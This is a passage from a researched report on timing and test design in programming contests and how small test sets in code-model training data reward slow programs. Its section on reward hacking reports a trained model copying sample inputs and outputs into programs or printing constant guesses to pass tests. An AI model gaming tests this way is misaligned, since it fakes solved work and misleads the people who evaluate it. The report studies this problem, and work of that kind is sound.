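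### Differences too small to time

If two algorithms are too similar in speed, no choice of input will separate them. The usual example is O(n log n) against O(n log² n). For 200,000 items, log₂ n is 17.6, so in theory the second should be about 18 times slower, but the real gap can be smaller than the factor of 3 that the Kattis rule needs. Suppose the slower program repeatedly halves the list and sorts every piece at every level. Shorter pieces take less time to sort, so the total is about half of n × (log₂ n)², or 9 times n × log₂ n. If the O(n log n) program uses an ordered set, which keeps its items sorted, each of its steps may take four times as long as a step of the other program. The USACO Guide notes that inserting an item into an ordered set is noticeably slower than binary search on an array, though both are O(log n). The gap is then a little over 2.

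A larger input hardly helps to separate two programs whose running times differ by a factor of log n, because logarithms grow so slowly. Going from 200,000 items to 2 million raises log₂ n from 17.6 to 20.9, so the ratio between the running times grows by only about a fifth, while both programs take at least ten times as long.

Giving the input a worst-case structure helps somewhat more. One common method for answering questions about paths in a tree cuts the tree into long strands and does one O(log n) lookup for each strand that a path crosses. A path can cross about log n strands, so a question can take O(log² n) steps. A tree that is a single chain has only one strand, so each question takes only O(log n) steps. Fu, Yang and colleagues recommend a complete binary tree with each node replaced by a chain of √n nodes. With 200,000 nodes, this tree has about 447 chains of 447 nodes each,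 and a path to the root crosses at most nine strands. Even on a tree designed to slow the method down, the extra factor is about half of the log n that the theory allows.

The choice of language can hide a much larger difference between algorithms. The earlier example compared an intended O(n√n) algorithm with a quadratic C++ program that handles sixteen items per step. If C++ performs 10⁹ steps a second and Python 10⁷, then with 57,600 items the intended algorithm takes 1.4 seconds in Python, while the quadratic program takes 0.2 seconds in C++. Any time limit that the Python program meets, the C++ program meets too. The Python program is faster only above 2.56 million items, where it takes almost seven minutes. Setting a separate limit for each language avoids this problem.

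Rejections of this kind seem to be fairly common. Zhang and colleagues reran 1,000 Codeforces programs that had received TLE verdicts, using more time and PyPy, the faster Python implementation, and 152 gave correct results. Some may have used the intended algorithm with too large a constant factor, but others probably used a slower algorithm and benefited from the extra time.

### What to do about close cases

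A problem's author can usually make a quadratic program time out while an O(n log n) one passes by raising the maximum n. Forišek describes a case where raising the maximum did harm, a task called Artemis at the 2004 International Olympiad in Informatics. The task asked for a rectangle containing exactly T of N given points, and the intended solution was O(N²). The organizers raised the maximum N so that a brute-force program they knew about would not score well. Several contestants then submitted correct O(N² log N) programs that timed out on the larger tests and earned about 40 points out of 100.

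A brute-force O(N³) program of a few lines could score 80 by printing the best answer it had found just before time ran out. No time limit can reject such a program, because it never exceeds the limit, and its answers on this task were usually right because a great many rectangles qualified. Forišek suggests asking instead how many rectangles of the smallest qualifying size there are. A program that stops before examining all the possibilities then gives the wrong number.

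An author who can't separate O(n log² n) from O(n log n) can also accept both, by putting a solution of each kind in the accepted folder and setting the time limit from the slower one. The problem becomes a little easier, but contestants no longer fail because of a factor they couldn't have estimated. Verhoeff and colleagues recommend writing slow reference solutions when judges want to rule out inefficient approaches. Their example is O(N³) against O(N), a gap wide enough to allow for differences in coding and language.

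The author can also give partial credit by dividing the tests into subtasks with different size limits. For example, a task might award 20 points for inputs of up to 400 items, another 30 for up to 7,500, and the last 50 for up to 200,000. By the USACO Guide's conservative table, a cubic program can handle the first limit and a quadratic one the second. Under Kattis' default settings for such tasks, a program earns a subtask's points only if it passes every test in it. Orac, an Australian training site, has the same rule and skips the rest of a subtask after three TLE verdicts.

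Without the all-or-nothing rule, programs that guess or stop early can collect points one test at a time. But Forišek notes that under this rule a small bug can make a contestant lose a whole group of tests. He proposes a stricter split for the Olympiad. A program would have to solve about ten small inputs correctly, and its score would depend on a separate set of 20 or more inputs of various sizes, on which it could time out but never give a wrong answer. The brute-force Artemis program would probably fail under his proposal, since it sometimes prints a wrong rectangle.

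Each subtask needs its own maximum-size and worst-case tests. In another 2004 Olympiad task, Hermes, the problem statement said that half of the tests would have at most 80 points. Half of them actually had at most 20, so a simple backtracking program solved more tests than contestants would have expected from the statement.

### Running slow programs on every test

Before the contest, the problem author should run every slow reference solution on all the tests and confirm that each one times out on at least one. Verhoeff and colleagues say that these solutions must fail "even if they were otherwise cleverly coded", and warn that judges may be surprised how well they do. In the Kattis format, too, a program in the too-slow folder only has to be too slow on at least one test.

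Suppose the judges for the tree problem write three slow programs. The first walks every path to the root. The second compares each node it reads with all the earlier children of the same parent to check for duplicates. The third searches the whole list of nodes to find each node's children. The author has built three tests with 200,000 nodes each: a random tree, a chain, and a star, with every other node attached directly to the root. The table gives the approximate number of steps in the slow part of each program. At 10⁹ steps a second, a program needs more than 2 billion steps to exceed a 2-second limit.

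| Slow program | Random tree | Chain | Star |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walks every path to the root | 2.4 million | 20 billion | 200,000 |
| Compares each node with its siblings | 200,000 | none | 20 billion |
| Searches the whole list for children | 40 billion | 40 billion | 40 billion |

With only the random tree, two of the three slow programs pass. Adding the chain leaves one passing, and adding the star leaves none. BAPCtools, a program for preparing contest problems, can print a table of which solutions pass which tests. Its documentation suggests using the table to find tests that reject the same solutions and removing duplicates. Here the random tree rejects no slow program that the chain and star don't already reject, although it may still expose wrong output.

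Test authors can also search for bad inputs automatically. *Generation of tests for programming challenge tasks using evolution algorithms* (2011) applies a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies a set of candidates and keeps the best ones, to a problem from the Timus Online Judge. No existing solution passed the resulting tests. The solutions may all have been inefficient, or the tests may have been too hard for the time limit. A test author therefore has to run the accepted solutions on every test, including the chain, where a recursive solution may crash.

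A TLE verdict for a slow reference solution is useful only if the algorithm caused it. A solution with an infinite loop times out even if the tests are far too small. Of the 1,000 rejected programs that Zhang and colleagues ran again, 176 gave wrong output when given more time. The author can rule out such bugs by checking that each slow program finishes with the right output on small inputs. Verhoeff and colleagues also recommend comparing the slow program's output with the intended solution's, because a slow, exhaustive program is easier to get right and can reveal mistakes in the intended solution.

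## How consistently can running time be measured?

The same program can take very different times on the same input, which can lead to a wrong verdict. *Wykorzystanie sprzętowych liczników zdarzeń do oceny wydajności algorytmów* (Acedański, 2009), a master's thesis on judging at the Polish Olympiad in Informatics, describes a program that ran more than 60 times slower on one processor than on another with a similar clock speed. In another task, the judges' own solution ran seven times slower on a 3 GHz processor than on a 2 GHz one. Judges can handle such differences by timing the reference solutions on the judging machine, as Kattis does, but times also vary between runs on the same machine.

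### Why identical code takes different times

Clock speed is the number of cycles a processor completes each second, and processors differ in how much work they do per cycle. In *Virtual Time Measurement in Programming Contests*, Dietrich and Kostka (2025) give the example of a Linux command that executed about 1.40 billion instructions in 2.07 billion cycles, or roughly two instructions every three cycles. In their experiments, the number of cycles per instruction varied between processors, even those from the same manufacturer.

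Memory can make a larger difference. A processor keeps recently used data in caches, which are small but much faster than main memory. Suppose a program makes 20 million reads at random positions in a 4 MB table, and each read takes 5 nanoseconds from the cache or 100 from main memory. If the processor has an 8 MB cache, the whole table fits and the reads take 0.1 seconds. With a 1 MB cache and the same clock speed, about three quarters of the reads go to main memory and the reads take about 1.5 seconds in total. Acedański presents his sixty-fold example in a section on caches.

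Compilers and their settings also affect running time. One of Acedański's test programs adds 3 to a variable 100 million times and never uses the result. Compiled without optimization, it takes 0.6 seconds on a 2 GHz processor. With optimization, a compiler can delete the loop, and the program finishes at once. A Codeforces user, tosivanmak, reported that a program exceeded the time limit there but took 2,155 milliseconds on AtCoder with the same test. The two sites may have used different processors, compilers or settings, so the cause is unclear.

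Even on one machine, times vary because programs share its resources. Programs on different cores compete for cache space and access to main memory. When the operating system moves a program to another core, the program loses some of its cached data and runs more slowly until it reloads that data. Many processors also slow down idle cores to save power, and a core needs a moment to regain full speed. In a Codeforces thread started by Marine7, one user points out that submitting the same code twice doesn't give exactly the same time.

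### CPU time and wall-clock time

A judge can measure wall-clock time, which is the time that passes while a program runs, or CPU time, which is only the time a processor spends on it. The two are almost equal for a program with one thread on an idle machine. Dietrich and Kostka timed a Linux command that took 0.956 seconds of CPU time and 0.958 seconds of wall-clock time.

Wall-clock time and CPU time can differ widely on a busy machine. If two programs that each need 1.2 seconds of CPU time share one core, both may take about 2.4 seconds of wall-clock time. Under a 2-second limit, a judge rejects both if it measures wall-clock time and accepts both if it measures CPU time.

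CPU time excludes the time a program spends waiting. A program that sleeps for an hour uses almost no CPU time, so a judge that limits only CPU time would wait an hour for it to finish. CPU time also adds up across cores. If a program runs four threads in parallel for half a second each, it uses 2 seconds of CPU time but only half a second of wall-clock time.

CPU time can still vary when the machine is busy. If another program fills the shared cache, the contestant's program waits longer for main memory, and the operating system counts that wait as CPU time. In *Learning Performance-Improving Code Edits* (2023), Shypula, Madaan and colleagues used CodeNet, a collection of contest submissions that lists each program's CPU time. They found these times inconsistent and measured the programs again.

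### How often noise changes a verdict

Suppose a correct program takes 1.8 seconds on average on one test, and the limit is 2.0 seconds. Suppose also that its measured times follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 5% of the average, or 0.09 seconds. The limit is then 0.2 ÷ 0.09 = 2.22 standard deviations above the average, and the program exceeds it about 1.3% of the time. If the problem has ten such tests and the errors are independent, the program passes them all with probability 0.987¹⁰, or about 0.88, so it fails at least one about 12% of the time.

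The table repeats the calculation for other average times, with the same limit and a standard deviation of 5% of the average.

| Average time | Chance of failing one test | Chance of failing at least one of ten |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6 s | less than 1 in a million | about 3 in a million |
| 1.7 s | 0.02% | 0.2% |
| 1.8 s | 1.3% | 12% |
| 1.9 s | 15% | 79% |

The risk rises steeply as a program's running time approaches the limit. A program is safe from noise of this size if it takes half the limit, which is the most time the Kattis rule allows an accepted reference solution.

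The 12% figure assumes that the errors on the ten tests are independent. If slowdowns last for the whole minute in which the machine judges a submission, the errors rise together, and the chance of failing at least one test falls towards 1.3%. The calculation also assumes that the errors are normally distributed. Interference can delay a program a great deal but can't make it much faster than it would be on an idle machine, so long delays are probably more common than a normal distribution predicts.

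Chambon and colleagues model noise as a mixture of two kinds. Proportional noise grows with the running time, as in the example above, while additive noise, such as the delay in starting a program, is about the same for short and long runs:

measured time = true time × (1 + proportional error) + additive error

The programs ran on a separate service that isolates each one from the others. The best-fitting line between stored times and new measurements included a fixed shift of 53 milliseconds. This was a systematic difference between two states of the service, but it shows how large an additive error can be. The original tests in the dataset took 88 milliseconds on average, so a shift of that size would add about 60% to a typical measurement.

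The same shift adds only 3% to the running time of a program that takes 1.8 seconds, raising its average to 1.853 seconds. But with the standard deviation still at 0.09 seconds, the chance of exceeding the 2-second limit on one test rises from 1.3% to about 5%.

Measurements taken at different times were therefore not directly comparable, even with isolation. Chambon and colleagues compared how the stored and new times ranked the programs. The rank correlation, which equals 1 when the orders match exactly, was 0.54 before they corrected for the drift and 0.96 afterwards. On the machines that also ran the training, measurements were so noisy that rerunning unchanged code moved its speed ranking among human solutions by an average of 41.2 percentage points.

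### Dedicated machines and reruns

Contests traditionally judge submissions on identical machines with carefully controlled software, running one submission at a time on each. According to Dietrich and Kostka, this is necessary to keep timing errors within a few percent. This setup rules out rented cloud machines, where other customers' programs may share the hardware.

Contests differ in how closely the judging machines match the contestants' machines. According to its *Competition Rules*, the 2016 Central European Olympiad in Informatics used grading hardware almost identical to the contestants'. The 2025 International Olympiad in Informatics did not guarantee an identical environment, because of differences in software configuration.

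Dedicated machines waste most of their capacity, because a modern processor has several cores and the judge uses only one. The first stage of the Polish Olympiad had about 1,000 contestants in 2007/08 and usually has about five tasks. If every contestant submitted one program per task, and each program ran for a second on each of 20 tests, judging would take 100,000 seconds of running time, or about 7 hours on four machines. If each machine could use eight cores at once, judging would take less than an hour.

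Acedański describes other problems from his time as an administrator of the Olympiad's judging system. When a machine broke, an identical replacement was expensive and sometimes impossible to find, and adding capacity often meant replacing every machine. The machines also stood idle between contests. Electricity for four computers cost only about 1,300 złoty a year, but the organizers couldn't easily share the machines with other contests. Running several virtual machines on one computer would have solved the sharing problem, but the virtual machines would have shared a cache and disturbed each other's timings.

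Even on a dedicated machine, a program whose running time is close to the limit may pass once and fail the next time. Dietrich and Kostka describe the custom of running such a program several times and checking whether any run finishes within the limit. In the example above, the correct program has about a two in a million chance of failing a single test three times in a row.

But reruns also help programs that are too slow. Suppose a program averages 2.1 seconds on its slowest test, with the same 5% noise. It passes a single run about 17% of the time, but at least one of three runs about 43% of the time. Accepting the best run therefore amounts to raising the limit slightly. This is reasonable if judges would rather accept a slightly slow program than reject a correct one, and it does little harm if the slow algorithms they want to reject take much longer than the limit.

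### Counting instructions

The Polish Olympiad now counts the machine instructions a program executes instead of relying on the clock. The idea goes back at least to 2006, when contest organizers announced it as an experiment in the University of Warsaw's *Notes about Exectime facilities*. For some tasks, they also supplied a library that moved input parsing from the contestant's program to the judge's, so that the parsing didn't count.

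Modern processors can count events such as executed instructions, cycles and reads from main memory. Acedański compared these measures and concluded that the instruction count is the only widely available one that doesn't depend on the processor model. Cycles would follow real time more closely on a particular machine, but the organizers wanted a measure that would work on any machine.

Dietrich and Kostka explain that the current tool, sio2jail, starts counting instructions when the contestant's program starts and ignores those that the operating system executes on its behalf. The counter notifies the judge when the program reaches its instruction limit. To convert instructions to seconds, the developers provide a program that ran for exactly 1 second on a reference machine. Suppose that program executes 2 billion instructions. A contestant's program that executes 3 billion then gets a time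 of 1.5 seconds, even if a busy machine took 4 seconds to run it.

An earlier tool, oitimetool, used Intel's Pin library to add instruction-counting code to a program as it ran. Adding a counting step before every instruction slowed Acedański's test program from 0.6 seconds to 2.7 seconds. He then added one step per block of instructions that always run together, increasing the count by the block's length, and the program took 0.8 seconds. Because oitimetool worked only on Intel processors, the organizers later replaced it with sio2jail, which reads the processor's own counter through Linux. They designed both tools to give the same time for the same program.

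Counting instructions makes limits easier to set. Under the old method, problem setters couldn't run their solutions on the judging machines, so they could only advise on the limit. An operator set it while uploading the problem, usually shortly before the contest. Sometimes no limit met the setters' requirements, and Acedański says the hurried changes that followed led to mistakes. With instruction counts, setters can choose the limit on their own computers and keep it when the organizers replace the judging machines. Judging machines can also use all their cores at once.

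Contestants can also measure their programs the way the judges do. The Polish Olympiad's instructions for contestants (Olimpiada Informatyczna, 2018) include a command that runs a program in an environment similar to the jury's.

### How the Polish Olympiad tested the method

After the contest, the organizers rejudged all the first-stage submissions from 2008 with oitimetool. The results correlated with those from conventional timing, with coefficients above 0.998. Dietrich and Kostka, who report this figure, both help run Polish olympiads, and Dietrich leads the technical team responsible for the method.

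Individual scores can still change even when the correlation is this high. Suppose the coefficients compare contestants' scores on a task, and the scores have a standard deviation of 35 points out of 100. One contestant in 20 could then gain or lose 10 points, with everyone else's score unchanged, and the correlation could still be 0.998. The 2008 contestants also wrote their programs for a judge that used the clock, and they might have written them differently for one that counted instructions.

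The organizers first used instruction counts officially in the 2011 final, which had fewer than 100 participants. They judged every submission by both real time and instruction count, and the contestant kept the higher score, so the new method could not cost anyone points. In 2011/12 they used only instruction counts in all three stages of the Olympiad.

### What an instruction count misses

An instruction that reads from main memory counts the same as one that reads from the cache, although it may take twenty times as long. If the program with 20 million random reads executes five instructions per read, it executes 100 million in total. At 2 billion instructions a second, its official time is 0.05 seconds, whether it really takes 0.1 seconds or 1.5.

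The method therefore favors programs that jump around in memory over programs that read it in order, which may sometimes be what judges want. The treap solutions mentioned earlier probably lost much of their time to scattered reads, and an instruction count would have penalized them less. Another user in the thread started by Marine7 explains that the Polish judge counts almost every instruction as one, and a reply calls it weird to count integer and floating-point operations equally. The same problem arises with division, which takes many times as long as addition on most processors.

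Judges still need a separate limit on real time, because a program that sleeps or waits for the operating system executes no instructions and might never reach its instruction limit. Dietrich and Kostka say that this rarely happens in contests. The instruction count also leaves out work that the operating system does for the program, so it understates the running time of a program that asks for its input in many small pieces. The count can also vary between runs if the program's behavior does, for example when it uses the current time to choose random numbers.

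Two other Polish contests, the Polish Collegiate Programming Competition and Algorithmic Engagements, the country's largest open contest, decided not to use the method, on the grounds that their contestants, who are students and professionals, and their problem setters had enough experience with real time to gain little from the change. This reason is sensible for contestants, but it leaves out the savings on judging machines, which would apply to any contest.

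### Simulated processors

Measuring running time consistently is harder in research on code optimization, which compares the speeds of two programs rather than one program's time with a limit. Shypula and colleagues tested how much faster noise alone could make one program look than another by timing 500 pairs of identical programs with Hyperfine, a precise timing tool. The ratio of the two times should have been 1 for every pair, but the average "speedup" was 1.12, with a standard deviation of 0.36, and the top 5% of pairs showed a speedup of 1.91. Chambon and colleagues shorten this to "1.91x spurious speedups on identical code", which makes the figure sound typical when it describes only the top 5% of pairs.

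Part of the 1.12 probably comes from averaging ratios. If one run takes twice as long as the other, the ratio is either 2 or 0.5, depending on which time is the numerator, and the average of the two is 1.25. Random errors in both directions can therefore look like an improvement on average. Shypula and colleagues counted a program as optimized if it was at least 10% faster than the original, so noise alone could have pushed many unchanged programs over that threshold.

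Shypula and colleagues switched to gem5, software that simulates a processor in detail, and configured it to imitate Intel's Skylake design. If a program does the same thing every time, gem5 gives the same time on every run, however busy the real machine is. Unlike an instruction count, the simulation can also account for reads from main memory taking longer than reads from the cache. They ran more than 42.8 million simulations to label their dataset.

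A simulated time is only as realistic as the simulated processor. Acedański considered simulation for the Olympiad but rejected it, partly because manufacturers keep many details of their processors secret and partly because simulation is slow. His 0.6-second test program took 33.7 seconds in Bochs, an emulator that doesn't model caches. At that rate, a 2-second program would take almost two minutes, and Acedański expected a more detailed model to be at least several times slower.

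Shypula and colleagues stopped simulations after two minutes and removed tests that often ran longer. They note that this cutoff may introduce slight variability, and that a different cutoff could change the results. The tests they removed probably required the most computation, and such tests are the most useful for telling a slow algorithm from a fast one.

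## What passes when the training tests are too small?

Contest judges build maximum-size and worst-case tests, but researchers who train models on the same problems usually can't get them. *CodeContests+* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a paper on rebuilding the tests of a public dataset, notes that most contest platforms publish their problem statements but not their tests. The USA Computing Olympiad is an exception, and AtCoder used to be one. To get AtCoder's official tests, He and colleagues had to use a partial archive on GitHub. For most other problems, dataset builders have to collect whatever tests are visible or make their own, and the usual methods produce short inputs.

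### Why the large tests are missing

CodeContests, the dataset that Li and colleagues built for AlphaCode, took many of its tests from Codeforces, which shows tests on its results pages after a contest. When they gathered the data, Codeforces cut off tests longer than about 400 characters, so the dataset kept only the shorter ones.

A number takes at least one digit and one separator, so 400 characters hold at most about 200 numbers. At 10⁹ steps a second, brute force checks all 19,900 pairs of 200 numbers in about 20 microseconds, and even a program that takes n³ steps finishes in 8 milliseconds. In the pair-sum problem, numbers can have ten digits, and only about 36 numbers that long fit, making 630 pairs.

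Even with the limit on length, tests can catch some slow programs. A number near 10¹⁸ takes only 19 characters, and a program that counts up to it by ones will not finish in time. A list of forty items also fits, and a program that tries every subset needs about 10¹² steps, or 18 minutes. The limit mostly helps quadratic and cubic programs, which become slow only on inputs with thousands of items.

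Li and colleagues made more tests by mutating existing ones. They flipped bits, raised or lowered numbers at random, and swapped or changed characters, then kept a new input if 30 correct solutions gave the same output on it. None of these edits makes a list much longer. A mutation might change the stated length from 5 to 6, but the list would still hold five numbers, making the input invalid. Many invalid inputs seem to have passed this check. Wang and colleagues wrote programs to test whether inputs obey the constraints in the problem statement, and only 67.1% of the 1.18 million generated tests in CodeContests did.

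A language model wrote TACO's inputs directly. That avoids the display limit, but a model can only write so much text in one answer. Wang and colleagues give the example of a graph with a million vertices. A maximum-size input for the pair-sum problem would be about 2.2 million characters long, and the model would also have to keep count of the numbers. When He and colleagues had GPT-4o write some of their inputs directly, their prompt capped each one at 300 characters. Newer datasets instead have a model write a short program that prints a long input.

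### AlphaCode's audit

In 2022 Li and colleagues checked by hand how many of the programs that passed such tests should have passed. A model with 1 billion parameters wrote up to a million programs for each CodeContests problem. They picked 50 problems at random from those where at least one program passed every test, and examined one passing program for each. They repeated this using the tests scraped from Codeforces without the mutated ones, and using APPS, an older public collection of coding problems, for which the model wrote 10,000 programs per problem.

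| Tests | Average tests per problem | Wrong output | Wrong output or too slow | Too slow only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APPS | 21 | 60% | 70% | 10% |
| CodeContests, before mutation and filtering | 12 | 62% | 88% | 26% |
| CodeContests, final version | 204 | 4% | 46% | 42% |

The last column is the difference between the two before it. In the final version of CodeContests, 2 of the 50 programs gave wrong output and 21 were slow positives.

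After Li and colleagues added tests, the share of slow programs among those that passed rose from 26% to 42%, because the new tests removed most of the wrong programs. Among programs with the right output, the slow share fell from 13 of 19 to 21 of 48. The new tests may have caught some slow programs, but Li and colleagues also dropped problems with too few tests, so the two samples come from different sets of problems.

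With a sample of 50, the margin of error around the 42% is about 14 percentage points either way. The audit's design also tends to find weaknesses, because a model that writes a million programs for a problem will probably write a brute-force solution at some point, and if the tests are small, the problem counts as solved. Passing programs from a model that makes ten attempts could be slow less often. But the audited problems came from the validation set, which had about 204 tests per problem. The training set had about 96 and did not go through the same filter, so its tests may well have let more slow programs through.

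He and colleagues cite this audit as showing that 46% of the programs that pass CodeContests' tests are correct but too slow. That figure includes the 4% with wrong output, so only 42% are correct but too slow.

AlphaCode's reported success rate of 34.2% on unseen CodeContests problems counts slow positives as solved. Its ranking in simulated Codeforces contests does not have this problem, because Codeforces judged those programs with its own tests.

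### What newer audits found

He and colleagues took programs written by language models and compared the verdicts from several sets of tests with the official verdicts. The table shows what share of the programs that passed each set were correct, for a weak and a stronger model. "Hard" means level 4 or above on a seven-level scale used by Luogu, a Chinese contest site.

| Tests | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, all problems | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, hard | GPT-4o, all problems | GPT-4o, hard |
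|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short inputs written directly by GPT-4o | 42% | 8% | 81% | 47% |
| CodeContests method | 52% | 11% | 85% | 58% |
| TACO | 61% | 18% | 88% | 63% |

On hard problems, more than four in five of the smaller model's programs that passed TACO's tests were wrong or too slow. Small inputs are not the whole explanation, because these figures count every kind of error and the directly written tests were also few, about ten per problem.

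Timeouts explain part of it. As mentioned earlier, they made up 30.0% of the incorrect programs written by models and 14.9% of those written by people. Tests that never make a slow program time out can reject it only if its output is also wrong. In the worst case, such tests would reject only about 70% of the models' incorrect programs but about 85% of the human ones. A dataset that does well when its builders check it against human submissions may therefore do worse on the programs a model writes in training.

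In *CodeHacker*, a paper on generating inputs that break specific programs, Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026) did such a check with human submissions in C++. On 1,000 problems, after removing invalid inputs, they found that CodeContests' tests rejected 76% of the incorrect submissions and TACO's rejected 84%. If timeouts were as common among these submissions as among the human ones that He and colleagues studied, slow programs could account for at most 15 of the 24 percentage points that CodeContests' tests missed. The rest would have to be programs that crashed or gave wrong output. Shi and colleagues do not give separate figures for slow programs, and they say their system still has difficulty detecting time and memory failures.

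Chambon and colleagues measured running times on the original CodeContests tests and found that 99% of runs took less than 0.463 seconds. The correct human solutions differed enough in speed to rank them on at most 3.8% of the problems. On larger inputs, this rose to 48.2%, even though all the solutions had already met a time limit, so the small tests had hidden most of the variation. Chambon and colleagues also call the tests in LiveCodeBench, a widely used benchmark of recent contest problems, too short to measure such differences. A model that learns to write slow programs may therefore not score lower on such a benchmark.

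The pair-sum program that passed TACO's tests is one example of what these percentages measure. He and colleagues give another, a C++ program by Qwen2.5-Coder-14B-Instruct. The problem gives the heights of up to 100,000 squares in a row and asks for the largest number of moves to the right that can be made, from any starting square, without going up. The intended algorithm scans the row once and restarts its count whenever the next square is higher. The model's program starts a new scan from every square and continues until the next square is higher, so it makes about 5 billion comparisons on a full-length row that descends all the way. It passed TACO's tests but failed AtCoder's official ones.

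A longer row would not have been enough to catch this program if the heights were random, because a walk over random heights usually ends almost at once. On such rows the program makes fewer than two comparisons per starting square on average, or about 170,000 in total for the longest row. It passed He and colleagues' large random inputs but timed out on a long row that descends all the way.

Official tests miss slow programs too, though probably much less often. *Beyond the Verdict* (2026), a paper on using an AI agent as a judge, reports a program that scored 100 on the official tests for a problem in the USA Computing Olympiad's highest division. After solving the main part of the problem, the program loops over groups of identical strategies. The agent built an input on which every game ends in a tie. The right answer is zero, but the loop runs for 200,000² = 4 × 10¹⁰ iterations and the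 program exceeds the time limit.

None of these papers reports an exponential program earning reward in training. The two programs that He and colleagues describe are quadratic and come from a check of the tests, not a training run. An exponential program could pass if every list in the tests had ten or fifteen items, as lists in sample inputs often do. But it would time out on a list of 40, and 40 small numbers fit within the 400 characters.

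An exponential method can also be fast enough for a given problem. One Codeforces problem is to turn one number into another, both at most 5 × 10⁸, by multiplying by 2 or 3. A recursive search can try both multiplications at every step. He and colleagues describe this search as inefficient, and they wrote a test to defeat it. The number of calls doubles with each level, but the values grow so fast that the search makes only about 20 million calls. A C++ program does that in a fraction of a second, so it should pass.

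### What small tests do to the reward

Suppose a model can solve a problem by brute force or with the intended algorithm. Its brute-force programs give the right output 80% of the time, because they are simple, while its attempts at the intended algorithm do so only 30% of the time. At the start of training, 90% of its attempts are brute force.

With small tests, both kinds of program earn the reward if their output is right. The average reward is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.75. Under GRPO, the training method described earlier, a pass scores about +0.58 and a failure about −1.73. Brute-force attempts score +0.12 on average, and attempts at the intended algorithm score −1.04, so training makes brute force more common. Training would push the model towards the intended algorithm only if the model could already write that algorithm correctly more than 80% of the time.

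Large tests reverse the direction. Brute force now earns nothing, and only 0.1 × 0.3 = 3% of attempts pass. But if every attempt in a group fails, they all have the same reward and the model learns nothing from the problem. With eight attempts per group, the chance that at least one passes is

1 − 0.97⁸ ≈ 0.22

so 78% of the groups are wasted. With small tests, only 10% of the groups would be wasted, the ones in which all eight attempts pass, but most of the others would teach the model the wrong thing.

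| Attempts that try the intended algorithm | At least one pass in a group of 8 | At least one pass in a group of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 10% | 22% | 62% |
| 30% | 53% | 95% |

Larger groups of attempts help, and He and colleagues used 32 per group. The process also speeds up once it starts, because each success makes the intended algorithm more likely next time. The top row shows the danger of training on small tests first. If those tests have made attempts at the intended algorithm very rare, large tests added later will reward almost nothing.

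The percentages in this example are invented, and real training seems to waste less. Chambon and colleagues report that ordinary training of a model with 7 billion parameters skipped 25% of its batches because every attempt had the same reward. Adding large tests raised this share by only 3 percentage points. With a stronger model, large tests lowered the share, because some attempts now failed on problems that every attempt had been passing.

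How the reward is calculated also matters. He and colleagues give a reward only for passing every test, but some setups use the fraction of tests passed. Suppose 2 of 20 tests are large. A correct brute-force program then gets 0.9, and brute-force attempts average at least 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. Attempts at the intended algorithm average more than 0.72 only if the failed ones pass over 60% of the tests. A fractional reward can therefore favor brute force even when the dataset contains good large tests.

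Few studies have measured whether ordinary training favors slow programs. Chambon and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 on the original tests and checked it on problems with better ones. Between steps 1,000 and 10,000, the share of its programs that were correct rose from 49.2% to 54.8%. The share that were both correct and in the faster half, compared with human solutions, fell from 22.2% to 21.1%, a drop small enough to be noise. The model got better at writing correct programs but no better at writing fast ones, which fits the idea that small tests don't reward learning efficient algorithms. The result does not show that the model switched from the intended algorithm to brute force, since smaller inefficiencies can also put a program in the slower half.

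### Is this reward hacking?

Reward hacking means earning reward by exploiting a flaw in how it is measured, without doing the task. In code, the clearest case is a program that recognizes the sample inputs and prints stored answers. *X-Coder* (2026), a paper on training a model with synthetic contest problems, reports a manual check of 700 programs that the trained model wrote for LiveCodeBench. Sixty of them showed signs of hacking. In 56, the model had copied in sample inputs and outputs, and the other four printed a constant or a similarly trivial guess. Fifty-nine of the 60 failed all the hidden tests, and the one that passed also contained a correct general algorithm.

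Unlike a program with stored answers, a brute-force program solves the stated problem on every input, given enough time, and nothing in its code refers to the tests. Small tests can catch stored answers if they differ from the samples, but they can't catch brute force. Brute force is therefore more likely to receive reward it shouldn't, even though it looks less suspicious.

For most of the cases here, "incomplete specification" seems a better description than "hacking". The argument for "hacking" is that the problem statement gives the largest input and usually the time limit, so a program that needs 40 seconds under a 2-second limit breaks a stated rule and is still rewarded. But training enforces only the reward, and Li and colleagues describe input-output examples as an under-specification of what a program should do. If the prompt leaves out the time limit, the model has no exact target.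 "Hacking" would fit a model that used brute force because it had worked out that the tests were small, but none of the papers discussed here shows this.

The distinction affects how to fix the problem. Searching programs for stored answers or references to the tests would not find the pair-sum program, and penalizing every nested loop would also penalize programs whose inputs are small enough for one. Larger tests catch slow programs regardless of why the model wrote them.

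Those tests still require a decision about which programs are too slow, and that decision can be hard to recover afterwards. *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors* (2026) used AI agents to look for faulty human submissions that had been accepted on 106 AtCoder problems. One agent found 589, of which 545 gave wrong output and 44 crashed. The study left time limits out of its bug counts because whether a slow accepted program is a mistake depends on what the problem's author meant to allow, and the researchers had no way to find that out.

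## How are large and worst-case tests added to training data, and do they help?

Researchers who rebuilt training tests in 2025 and 2026 had language models write generators, short programs that print long inputs. Their methods differ mainly in how they get the model to choose inputs that make slow programs time out. Length alone is often not enough to do that, as in the earlier example of the row of falling heights.

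### Describing the slow programs first

For each problem, He and colleagues have GPT-4o write ten short inputs and a generator that prints a random input within the problem's bounds. They run the generator 20 times. If the problem has a few kinds of answer, such as yes and no, the model instead writes a generator for each kind.

The random generator usually picks the size of the input at random too. For the pair-sum problem, it picks a list length between 2 and 200,000. The longest of 20 such lists has about 190,000 numbers on average, enough to make brute force time out. The method is less reliable when two independent sizes must both be large. The chance that at least one of 20 inputs has both sizes in the top tenth of their ranges is only 18%.

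He and colleagues use a separate prompt to catch flawed programs that pass tests with large random inputs. It instructs the model to describe several flawed solutions, such as brute force, and then situations where they would give wrong output or exceed the time limit. The model writes one generator for each situation. The prompt also instructs it to skip inputs that are merely as large as possible, because the random generator should already cover those.

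One example problem in the prompt gives a string of up to 100,000 letters and asks the program to repeatedly delete pairs of equal neighbors until none are left. The intended algorithm reads the string once and keeps the surviving letters on a stack, removing the top letter whenever the next one matches it. A slower program scans the whole string, deletes every equal pair it finds, and starts again. The table shows how many letters the slower program reads on three strings of the maximum length.

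| String | Rounds of deletion | Letters read |
|---|---|---|
| Random letters | a few | under 1 million |
| Equal pairs side by side, as in "aabbcc" | 1 | 100,000 |
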